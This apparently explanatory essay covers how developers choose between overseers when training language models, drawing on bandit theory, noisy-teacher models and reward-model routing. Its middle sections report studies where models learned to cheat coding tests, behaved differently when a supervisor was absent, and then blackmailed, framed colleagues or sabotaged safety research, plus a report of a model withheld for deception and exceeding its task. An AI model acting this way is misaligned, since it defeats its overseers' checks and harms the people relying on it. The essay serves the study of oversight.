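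The logarithm appears because the developer needs more certainty to rule out an overseer for longer. According to *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012), the formula gives roughly the number of uses after which an overseer as good as A would have less than a 1 in T chance of producing results like B's. A mistake could affect up to T later uses, so a 1 in T chance of making one is small enough to accept. Knowing A's accuracy in advance would hardly reduce the number of uses needed, because the uncertainty that matters is about B.

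For 100,000 labels, the minimum number of uses of B rises only to about 1,270, so B's share falls from about 10% to just over 1%. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) notes that the limit is strictly true only as the number of uses goes to infinity, so it is a rough guide for 10,000 uses. The limit applies to strategies that must work without strong evidence against B, so a developer who has such evidence need not use B 1,000 times.

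The model assumes that the developer sees results only from the overseer they use. But developers can compare the accuracy of overseers' labels by having each overseer label the same items, so this limit matters mainly for learning how valuable those labels are for training.

### Knowing the size of the gap

Knowing which overseer is better is sometimes not enough. If A costs ten times as much as B, the developer needs to know how much better A is before deciding whether to pay for it. A strategy that keeps regret low measures this difference poorly, because it soon stops using the weaker overseer and collects few results from it.

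Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. For any strategy, there are cases in which the error in the estimated gap, multiplied by the square root of the regret, is at least some constant. Roughly, regret grows in proportion to the number of times the developer uses the weaker overseer, while the error shrinks with the square root of that number. Halving the error therefore requires about four times the regret.

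In the labelling example, a developer who used B for 1,000 of the 10,000 labels would typically misjudge the five-point gap in accuracy by about 1.3 points. Splitting the labels equally would reduce that error to about 0.8 points but raise the number of extra wrong labels from 50 to 250.

Simchi-Levi and Wang also designed a method with a parameter, α, that ranges from 0 to 1. The method compares both arms until one is clearly worse, then keeps using the worse arm with a probability proportional to 1/t^α, where t is the number of uses so far. At α = 0 the probability stays constant, which gives the best estimate of the gap between the arms but the most regret. At α = ½ the probability falls a hundredfold by the 10,000th use. Every setting is Pareto optimal, meaning that no method can improve either the estimate or the regret without worsening the other, apart from constant and logarithmic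 factors.

In their online appendix, Simchi-Levi and Wang simulated 1,000 uses of two arms with very different rewards, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The average estimate was close to the truth at every setting, but the estimates from single runs varied more as α rose. A developer will usually have only one run, so this variation matters. Equal randomization gave the most reliable estimates, but its regret kept growing throughout.

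Later work has found the same conflict in more complicated settings. *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* (2024) proves it for experiments that estimate a treatment's effect separately for different kinds of people, which resembles comparing overseers on different kinds of prompt. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a version for experiments where one person's treatment affects other people's results. Before the test, a developer should decide whether they need to know how much better one overseer is or only which one is better, because measuring the difference requires more use of the weaker overseer.

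### Three assumptions behind the arithmetic

The calculations with a fixed N assume that the developer knows how many later decisions the test can improve, but a new overseer or a change of plan may make the comparison obsolete. Suppose the developer expects 1,000 batches and tests B on 60 of them. If a much better overseer replaces both A and B after 250 batches, the test will have lost about 6 points more than it gained, on average.

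Stallard and colleagues handle uncertainty about the horizon by assuming a constant chance that something better will come along. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 per batch, the developer can plan roughly as if the horizon were 1,000 batches. For very long horizons, the exact length matters little if the developer can stop the test early. Chernoff found it remarkable how little changed when the horizon went from a million to ten billion. But a developer who expects between 100 and 300 more batches cannot ignore the difference, because the 50-batch test loses points at one end of that range and gains them at the other.

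The developer must also be able to observe the outcome. Anscombe's model assumes that results are available as soon as each pair is treated, whereas a flaw in an overseer's labels may show only after long training. Noisier measurements also make the test less valuable. If the noise per batch were 30 points instead of 10, the 50-batch test would need nearly 1,000 later batches to make up for the worse supervision during the test.

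A biased measurement is worse because it can give the information a negative value. Suppose the trusted test overrates B by 3 points per batch without the developer knowing. After the 50-batch test, the developer would switch to B 73% of the time and lose an average of 0.19 points on every later batch. A longer horizon would increase the total loss.

Finally, the arithmetic assumes that each bad batch loses a fixed number of points and does no further harm, so gains on enough later batches can make up for any loss during the test. Not everyone will accept that, since the people who use the model during the test may not be the ones who benefit later. Chernoff suggested one adjustment, adding an extra penalty whenever a patient gets the treatment that currently looks worse. If the developer gives losses during the test double weight, the 50-batch test needs about 370 later batches instead of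 185.

A fixed deduction for the harm is not enough if the harm persists. Suppose each batch labeled by B teaches the model a habit that A's labels never remove, and that this habit lowers the score on every later batch by 0.01 points. After 50 test batches, the model loses 0.5 points on each later batch, while the information from the test adds only 0.27. Each later batch therefore adds more loss than gain, so no number of later batches makes the test worthwhile.

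## Whether the harm from weak supervision can be undone

In the last example, overseer B taught the model a lasting habit that did more harm than the information from the test did good. If the developer had saved a copy of the model before the test, they could restore it to remove the habit and would still know how B had performed, though they would have to repeat 50 batches of training. Whether the test is worthwhile can therefore depend more on whether the developer can undo the effects of B's labels than on how bad the labels are.

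### Three kinds of harm

The mildest harm stops when A returns. The model learned less from B's labels than it would have from A's, but nothing it learned from B hinders later training. Most of the calculations so far are based on harm of this kind.

Other harm stays in the model, which may have learned to pad its answers or to cheat on tests. A's labels may never correct the habit if A's batches rarely bring it out. Restoring a copy saved before B's first batch removes the habit completely, but it also removes everything else the model has learned since. A developer who tests B on batches 101 to 150 and discovers the damage at batch 400 has to go back to batch 100, losing the training from B's 50 batches and from the 250 that A supervised afterward. They can reuse some of A's labels, but they have to run the training again.

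Finally, restoring a saved copy of the model does not undo harm the model has already caused, such as to a patient who followed its bad medical advice or a company that installed its insecure code. Damage can also pass to other models if the developer has used the damaged one to write their training data or judge their answers.

The size of the harm matters as well as its permanence. If a chatbot gives slightly worse restaurant tips for a week, nobody can undo that, but few people would give up a useful experiment to prevent it. Harm that is both large and permanent can rule out a test no matter how much the developer would learn.

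### How flawed supervision spreads

A saved copy matters most if flawed supervision on one task changes how the model behaves on others. The best-studied example is reward hacking on coding tasks, where the overseer is often a set of automatic tests that a model can learn to pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in the company's production training environments became misaligned much more broadly. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

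Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used 103 coding problems and made the tests wrong so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and its instructions hinted at both tricks. The researchers then scored it on ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but there was no such rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

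Each run lasted only 24 training steps. Once the model cheated every time, all its attempts earned the same reward, so it could learn almost nothing more from the tests. In one set of runs, misalignment then stayed flat for the rest of training. The damage came with the switch to cheating, whereas the earlier arithmetic assumed that it built up evenly from batch to batch. A shorter test of B would have been safer only if it had ended before the switch.

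The effect varies a great deal between models, and between runs of the same model. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce it with four open models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). When the prompt described the tricks, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one run, Olmo 32B framed the colleague 27% of the time, while GPT-OSS 20B did so 4% of the time. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, barely changed. In another experiment, two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. A developer who tries an overseer once and sees little harm may therefore have been lucky.

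Supervision can also be flawed because the overseer is sometimes absent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) revisits a 2017 test called "absent supervisor", in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal. The shortest path runs through a square where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. A hidden score includes the penalty either way.

Çağatan and Zhao trained four language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible score. Before training, all four did badly on both the visible and hidden scores, with no gap between the two. Afterwards, the largest model's visible score was about 40 and its hidden score about 25, while the smallest models' hidden scores stayed near zero. The gap remained when the models were prompted to explore, given a longer memory, or credited more precisely for individual moves. The models found the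 shortcut almost at once, and after that training gave them little incentive to try the longer path.

The models were not told about the penalty, so a model that took the shortcut was not disobeying its instructions. The researchers also never trained the models on the hidden score, so the experiment does not show whether a better overseer could have corrected them. More training on the same flawed signal did not remove the gap, which is a reason not to extend a test of B in the hope that further training will fix the problems.

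### Strong models and weak labels

Weak labels do not always do this much damage, and a strong model often becomes better than the overseer that trained it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and measured how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% when trained on correct labels, a score of 70% after training on weak labels recovers half the gap.

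On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded confident answers, even ones that contradicted the labels. It probably recovered this much because it could already do the tasks, and the labels only had to bring out that ability. Results were much worse on the task closest to what overseers A and B do, which is predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On that task, strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

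Better weak labels can help. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and trained weak models to judge the answers using those arguments. Training the strong model on the resulting labels recovered between 57% and 77% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels on four datasets, compared with 30% to 51% for ordinary weak labels. But the gaps were small. On the dataset of human preferences, the weak model scored 48.8% and the strong model trained on correct labels scored 50.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so recovering 70% of that two-point gap means very little.

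I would not read these results as contradicting the ones on reward hacking, because the training was different.

Burns and colleagues trained the strong model to copy a fixed set of labels and left out the reinforcement-learning step. Fixed labels contain an overseer's mistakes, but the model cannot find more of them by trying different answers, as it can in reinforcement learning. B is therefore probably less dangerous when it labels a fixed set of answers than when it scores the model's answers during training.

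### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also limit the spread through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the unwanted behavior is acceptable in this setting. One of the prompts Jose and Stastny used included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their models still learned to cheat but scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to. The usual explanation is that cheating with permission gives the model no reason to act badly elsewhere.

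According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies that Anthropic tested, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their models. The prompt seems to be needed during the flawed training. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model beforehand with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model came to praise reward hacking and defended it in debates. After it learned to cheat, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received no inoculation.

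The main difficulty for a developer testing B is that an inoculation prompt has to describe the flaw. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work in which the wording had to be quite specific. A developer who suspects that B rewards cheating can write such a prompt, but the test is partly meant to discover flaws in B that nobody has thought of.

### What later training repairs

If the developer has no saved copy, or does not want to lose later training, they can train the model on A's labels and hope this corrects what B taught. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a similar repair in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. After 10,000 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When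 the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code training, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that cue.

The 0.41% rate is low, so the later training had repaired most of the damage. Mixing good and bad examples worked much less well. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22% of the questions with the coding cue. This suggests that a developer should put B's batches in one block and then return to A, instead of scattering them through the run. The evidence is tentative because the researchers did not set out to compare these two schedules.

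Inoculation can leave similar harm behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under a prompt saying that it was a model that gives wrong answers to such questions. When they later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, about 12% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had trained on wrong answers it wrote itself, and about 22% if another model had written them. They saw no misalignment in the model trained on its own answers when the prompt was only similar or had the opposite meaning.

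### When a single mistake is too many

In the earlier labelling example, a strategy that kept regret low had to use B for about 1,000 of 10,000 labels. If each use had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing irreparable harm, the chance of at least one such harm would be 63%. Over a longer horizon, the minimum number of uses would keep growing, and the chance of harm would approach certainty. The regret guarantee does not account for this risk, because it treats every mistake as the loss of a limited number of points.

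Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. In their model, an agent faces a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99% safe at each step has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe over ten steps but only a 37% chance over a hundred. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

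The paper's first result is that if the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, then in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in the others. The agent asks fewer questions than there are sections, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and these risks compound over a long run.

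The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues also assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight, asks the mentor what to do at random moments, and lowers the weights of rules that predicted the wrong action. At other times it picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action the rule gives for the current one. The agent takes that action if it finds such a situation and otherwise asks for help. Learning the rules makes mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps the remaining mistakes from being very dangerous.

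With this algorithm, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the upper bound on the share of steps with help requests shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Making a run a million times longer reduces the bound on help requests by 90% when n is 1, but by only about 28% when n is 10. Describing a prompt to a language model would probably take far more than ten numbers, so the guarantee has little direct use in training.

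The algorithm also could not reveal that B was the better overseer if A were the mentor, because the agent stays safe by learning to act like the mentor and does not test whether another way of acting would be better. A developer could still borrow part of the idea by letting B label only prompts similar to ones that a trusted overseer has checked, and sending unfamiliar prompts to that overseer. The developer would then learn nothing about B on unfamiliar prompts, where B might have been most useful.

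### Declining to release a model

A developer who discovers serious damage at the end of training can still prevent most of the harm it could do in the world by not releasing the model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

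OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI gave up that improvement, at least for a time, and Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* describes the decision as a delay. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, which presumably made waiting easier than it would have been for a developer with no other recent model to sell.

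Jackson objects that a private company should not make such decisions. The same worry applies to a developer who justifies a risky test of B by promising to withhold the model if it turns out badly. The developer would have to keep that promise after paying for the training and while competitors were releasing models. Even a withheld model can do harm during internal testing if it has access to real accounts or the internet.

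### Damage that nobody notices

Restoring a copy and withholding a model both depend on somebody noticing the damage. Dubiński and colleagues' repaired model would have passed the standard tests, and they found the remaining misalignment because they knew what the bad training data looked like. With the right cue, 0.41% of the model's answers were misaligned, so a tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. Without the cue, they would need roughly ten times as many. A developer who tests B should therefore record which batches B labelled and later test the model on prompts that resemble them.

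Asking the model about its views is less reliable. The model trained on Jose and Stastny's synthetic documents expressed the intended beliefs but still became more misaligned than the others. Reading the model's written reasoning can also mislead. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model worked on an honest solution in its reasoning but then cheated.

The chance of noticing lasting damage can decide whether the test is worthwhile. With 1,000 later batches, the 50-batch test has an expected net gain of about 220 points. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B does lasting damage that loses 5 points on every later batch. The expected loss is 1,000 points if nobody would notice, but a developer who would notice at once and restore a saved copy would only have to repeat the training. Ignoring that extra training, the test is worthwhile only if the chance of missing the damage is below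 22%. Having 10,000 later batches raises this limit only to about 27%, because undetected damage grows with the number of batches, as does the value of the information. A developer who cannot say how likely they are to notice the damage should treat it as permanent when deciding whether to run the test.

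## When a less accurate teacher is more informative

So far, the only reason to test B has been to find out whether it is the better overseer. A developer can also have reason to ask an overseer known to be less accurate, because its mistakes can reveal how much better one answer is than another. Researchers who study this case call overseers "teachers". They treat each teacher's accuracy as more or less known and try to learn the value of the answers.

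### How mistakes reveal the size of a gap

Most of this research uses the Boltzmann model of a noisy teacher. If answer X is worth Δ points more than answer Y, the teacher picks X with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

The rationality parameter, β, measures how closely the teacher's choices follow the values. A teacher with β = 0 picks at random, and a teacher with a very high β almost always picks the better answer. The reward model formula given earlier is the case where β = 1. In this model, teachers make most of their mistakes on close comparisons. With β = 1, a teacher picks the better answer 88% of the time if it is 2 points better, but only 55% of the time if it is 0.2 points better.

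A perfect teacher would pick X every time in both cases, so the developer would learn that X is better but not by how much. Suppose instead that 100 teachers with β = 1 compare the answers and 73 of them pick X. With P = 0.73, the gap is ln(P/(1 − P))/β, or about 1 point. The size of the gap affects how hard reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the better answer.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the most rational teacher is not always the most informative. In their analysis, the information in one answer is proportional to β² × P × (1 − P). A higher β makes choices respond more sharply to the gap, which raises the first factor, but it also makes the choice more predictable, which drives P × (1 − P) towards zero. For a gap of 1 point, the formula implies the following:

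| β | How often the teacher picks the better answer | Answers needed to measure the gap with a typical error of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |

The best teacher for measuring this gap is wrong about 8% of the time. Even a teacher who is wrong 27% of the time measures it slightly better than one who is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the developer only wants to know which answer is better, they should ask the most accurate teacher.

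A noisy teacher's mistakes are useful because they are more common when the answers are close. Adding random errors to a perfect teacher's choices would not have the same effect, because those choices contain no information about how close the answers were. But a developer could get that information by asking an accurate teacher to score each answer. The annotators for the PRISM dataset gave scores, which Liu and colleagues converted into preference pairs for their experiments. The case for a noisy teacher is strongest when teachers can say only which answer they prefer.

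### Accurate teachers first, noisier ones later

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a simulated restaurant recommendation system. Each restaurant had a cleanliness rating, a spiciness rating and a label for whether it suited vegans. The system had to learn how much each feature mattered, as a weight between −10 and 10. It could ask 21 simulated teachers, who shared the same weights but had β values spread evenly from 0 to 4.

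For each of 100 queries, the system received two random restaurants, calculated which teacher's answer would most reduce its expected error, and asked that teacher. The researchers repeated this 100 times with new weights. The system learned the weights more accurately than when it always asked the most rational teacher, always asked the teacher with β = 1, or picked a teacher at random.

The learner started with accurate teachers and later switched to noisier ones. At first it did not know which restaurant in a pair was better, and the fastest way to find out was to ask an accurate teacher. Once it could predict an accurate teacher's choice, it could learn more from a teacher who sometimes got close comparisons wrong.

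But the noisier teachers were still good judges. With weights this large, about half of all random pairs differ by more than 17 points. At a 17-point gap, even a teacher with β = 0.2 picks the better restaurant 97% of the time. The experiment supports asking slightly fallible teachers about close comparisons, but it provides less evidence about asking bad ones.

### The hidden utility bandit

The restaurant system could ask questions for free, and its only task was to learn. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that must also collect valuable items while it learns. In the paper's hidden utility bandit, the system either pulls an arm or asks a teacher each turn. Pulling an arm produces an item whose value counts towards the system's total, but the system sees only the item, not its value. Asking a teacher uses up the turn,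 may carry a fee, and produces one comparison between two items.

In one of the researchers' examples, which uses invented figures, a system recommends AI conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 points to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. ICLR's papers are 80% application and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. ICML's are 20% application and 80% benchmark, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth 6 points instead, the ranking of the three types would not change, but ICML would lead by 5.2 to 5.0. So a perfect teacher who only ranked the types of paper could not tell the system which conference to recommend.

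Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection, tracks probabilities for the possible values and for what each arm produces. Before each turn, it simulates many sequences of future pulls and questions, then takes the action with the highest estimated total. It can therefore compare the loss from asking a question with the benefit several turns later, whereas Barnett and colleagues' method accounts only for the effect of the next answer.

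The researchers ran Active Teacher Selection on 20 versions of the conference task, 25 times each, for 1,000 turns. The teachers were three professors with β of 0, 0.01 and 50. For comparison, simpler systems explored at random for the first 50, 100 or 200 turns, estimated the values from the answers of the professor with β = 0.01, and then recommended one conference for the rest of the run. All of these systems found the best conference and recommended it about three times as often as a system that acted at random. Active Teacher Selection earned the most and estimated the values most accurately. When it could choose when to ask but was assigned a professor at random, it usually failed to find the best conference.

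These results support letting the system choose which teacher to ask, but they are weak evidence for choosing a noisy one. With the values above, the professor with β = 0.01 would prefer an application paper to a theory paper only 52% of the time. The developer would need about 40,000 such answers to measure a gap in value with a typical error of 1 point, and each run had only 1,000 turns. The simpler systems had to rely on this professor, so much of Active Teacher Selection's advantage probably came from being able to ask the accurate one.

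In a second experiment, the arms were two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine, and the teachers were medical tests. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a PCR test $62, and the more expensive tests were more accurate (higher β). Active Teacher Selection found the better vaccine with few tests. The systems with a fixed exploration period also found it but tested too much. A system that picked arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than Active Teacher Selection, although it never learned which vaccine was better. Testing cost more than it gained during the trial, so its value depended on the patients who would be vaccinated afterwards.

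### What choices cannot reveal

The calculations above assume that the developer knows β. Otherwise, the developer can infer only the product βΔ from a teacher's choices. A teacher who picks X 73% of the time may have β = 1 and be comparing answers 1 point apart, or have β = 0.1 and be comparing answers 10 points apart. Doubling every value and halving every β would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can separate β from Δ.

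Asking two teachers the same question shows which is more rational. If one picks X 73% of the time and the other 95%, the natural logarithms of their odds are about 1 and 2.9, so the second teacher's β is about three times the first's. Freedman and colleagues prove that this method places teachers on a common relative scale, and that knowing the true gap in value between one pair of options would make the scale absolute.

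In a test on two simulated teachers with β of 0.01 and 1, the method's reported mean squared error in estimating β was 0.061. That is a typical error of about 0.25, which is small enough to tell the two teachers apart but 25 times the noisier teacher's β. Because the formula for the gap divides by β, this error would make the noisier teacher's answers useless for measuring gaps.

The developer often doesn't need to know the absolute scale, because multiplying every value by ten would not change which conference is best. The scale matters when the developer has to compare values with something else, such as the price of a label.

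The relative scale depends on teachers answering some of the same questions, and on β staying the same across questions. In their survey, Liu and colleagues point out that an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. For their experiment with PRISM, they therefore sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each combination. To fix the scale, they set β to 1 for every group on the first topic. This assumes all groups are equally rational on that topic, which a developer might well want to check.

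Choosing the teacher made little difference in that experiment. The researchers trained reward models on 5,000 labels and had them pick the best of two to four answers to each question. With labels selected in batches of 50, the picked answers had an average human score of 69.3 when the algorithm chose only the teachers and 68.7 when it selected both questions and teachers at random. With batches of 100, those scores were 69.1 and 69.3. Choosing both the questions and the teachers gave the highest score for each batch size, at 69.7 and 69.8.

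A developer can also estimate β by asking teachers about cases where the values are known. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that this worked much better than assuming β = 1 when simulated teachers were very noisy, and that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a teacher picks the worse of two answers that are 2 points apart. A developer who assumes β = 1 gives this mistake a 12% chance, while one who assumes β = 5 gives it a 1 in 22,000 chance and so may all but rule out the true values after seeing it once.

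### When the mistakes are not random

The argument for noisy teachers holds only if their mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap grows, at a rate the developer knows. If a teacher instead clicks the wrong button 5% of the time regardless of the gap, a developer who applies the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 will conclude that every pair differs by 2.9 points.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses range from stable preferences to answers that reflect no preference at all. If people with no opinion split evenly between X and Y, the formula will treat X and Y as equally good.

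Systematic bias can mislead the developer about which answer is better. Suppose X is 1 point better than Y, but Y is longer, and a teacher with β = 1 treats the extra length as worth 1.5 points. The teacher will pick X only 38% of the time, and the developer will conclude that Y is half a point better.

A known bias, however, can add information. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and had an algorithm work out their goals from their behaviour. In one example, a driver had one of four sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same with all four, so the algorithm learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the algorithm learned about half of what there was to know about their preferences.

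That worked because the algorithm had an accurate model of how far ahead each driver planned. Chan and colleagues found that an algorithm that treated biased people as merely noisy could end up with worse estimates than it had before observing anyone. Modeling the correct type of bias often gave better results, even when the estimate of its strength was wrong. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β partly made up for short-sightedness in simulated teachers, but not for excessive optimism.

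The harm from a small error in the model of the teacher depends on the kind of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias of the worst kind can make the inferred values arbitrarily wrong. They also show that, under further assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the model.

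By Lambert's rule of thumb, human labels are noisy and AI labels are biased, so the argument suits human annotators better than AI judges. If B is an AI judge that overrates long answers, its mistakes mostly reveal how long the answers are.

### When the label also trains the model

In the experiments on choosing teachers, a teacher's answer changed only what the system believed about the values. Training labels also change how the model behaves, and the effect of a noisy teacher's mistakes depends on how the developer uses the labels.

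If the developer includes each teacher's β when fitting a reward model, the teachers' mistakes help measure the gaps in quality between answers. The standard method instead treats all teachers as equally rational. Suppose the better answer is always 1 point ahead, and a teacher with β = 1 labels all the medical questions while a teacher with β = 5 labels all the cooking questions. With enough labels, the reward model will learn a gap of 1 point for medicine and 5 points for cooking. Reinforcement learning will then push the model much harder to improve its cooking answers, although the improvements are worth the same in both subjects. An algorithm that sends certain questions to noisy teachers can cause the same distortion unless the reward model accounts for which teacher answered.

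Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model where the developer could correct for β. If each pair gets only one label, every mistake pushes the model towards the worse answer. On pairs 1 point apart, a teacher with β = 1 would mislabel about 270 of every 1,000, while a teacher with β = 5 would mislabel about 7. Correct labels would still outnumber mistakes, but the developer would be training on many more errors than necessary.

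A developer can therefore learn from B's mistakes without letting B supervise any batches. B can label the same pairs as A, and the developer can fit a reward model to both sets of labels, with a separate β for each overseer. The developer can then compare the fitted scores with the reference judge's verdicts and, if B's mistakes are biased, discard B's labels before they affect the main model.

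## Methods that choose the overseer during training

In the experiments on choosing teachers, the system knew roughly how accurate each teacher was. Two recent methods work without this knowledge and learn which overseer to use while the model trains. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) chooses one reward model for each batch of prompts. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes BayesianRouter, which chooses one for each preference pair. Both methods let weaker overseers label part of the main run to find the better ones, so their results give some idea of how much this exploration harms or helps training.

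### How LASeR picks a reward model

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a pool of four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each. At each step, LASeR takes sixteen prompts and picks one reward model for all of them. Llama writes 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and LASeR turns the scores into ten preference pairs per prompt. It then trains Llama on the pairs with direct preference optimization. Finally, it gives the reward model a grade between 0 and 1, which is higher when the training loss on its labels was lower. (The training loss is the number that training tries to reduce. It is low when the model agrees with the labels.)

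The grades guide later picks through an algorithm called LinUCB. For each reward model k, LinUCB calculates

c·θₖ + α√(c·Aₖ⁻¹c)

and picks the reward model with the highest result. Here c is a list of numbers that summarizes the batch's prompts, and θₖ is a list of weights fitted to the grades that k has earned so far. The first term is therefore the grade LinUCB expects k to earn on this batch. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix Aₖ keeps track of the batches k has labelled, and the bonus is large when k has labelled few batches like this one. The constant α sets how much the bonus counts.

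If all batches were alike, the expected grade for reward model k would be its total grade divided by n + 1, where n is the number of times LinUCB has used k, and the bonus would be α/√(n + 1). Suppose α is 0.5. A reward model with a total grade of 60 after 99 uses scores 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. Another with a total of 2 after three uses scores 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, so LinUCB picks it despite its lower expected grade. If the second model keeps receiving a grade of 0.5 per batch, its bonus will shrink enough after eight more uses for LinUCB to switch back to the first.

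### What LASeR gained

The model trained with LASeR averaged 76.3% accuracy across three reasoning tests. Training with only Zephyr-7B-Alpha, the reward model a developer would probably have picked because it ranked highest in the pool on a public leaderboard, gave 74.9%. The best single reward model turned out to be Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, with 75.1%. Averaging the scores of all four reward models gave 73.7%, and an ensemble that kept only the pairs its members agreed on most reached 75.4%. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with five random seeds, and the results varied by less than half a point, so luck probably does not explain LASeR's lead.

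LASeR is meant to improve results by matching reward models to prompts, and on a varied set of user requests its choices did differ by type of request. It picked Qwen about half the time for mathematics, but for creative writing it picked two lower-ranked reward models more often than Qwen. On the reasoning tests, however, matching seems to have contributed little. Replacing LinUCB with Exp3, a bandit algorithm that ignores the prompts, gave an average of 76.4%.

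Picking a reward model at random for each batch gave 74.7%, only 0.4 points below Qwen alone. But the random version took longer to settle, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it for 25 rounds instead of 10. The 0.4-point gap therefore understates the disadvantage of unguided exploration, because it doesn't include the extra training.

They also went back to an untrained copy of the model and trained it on the reasoning tasks using the choices the bandit had learned on the user requests, without any further learning about the reward models. The average was 76.2%, almost the same as before. In this case, a developer could have done all the exploration in one run and kept it out of the next.

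### How BayesianRouter picks a reward model

BayesianRouter starts with side-by-side labelling. Wu and Lu collected about 50,000 preference pairs that humans had already labelled, had four small reward models label them too, and recorded which models labelled each pair correctly. They then trained a small language model to predict which of two reward models is more likely to be right when they disagree on a pair. The training produces a list of weights for each reward model, describing the kinds of pairs it handles well. Wu and Lu call this the offline part because it happens before the main run and stays fixed during it.

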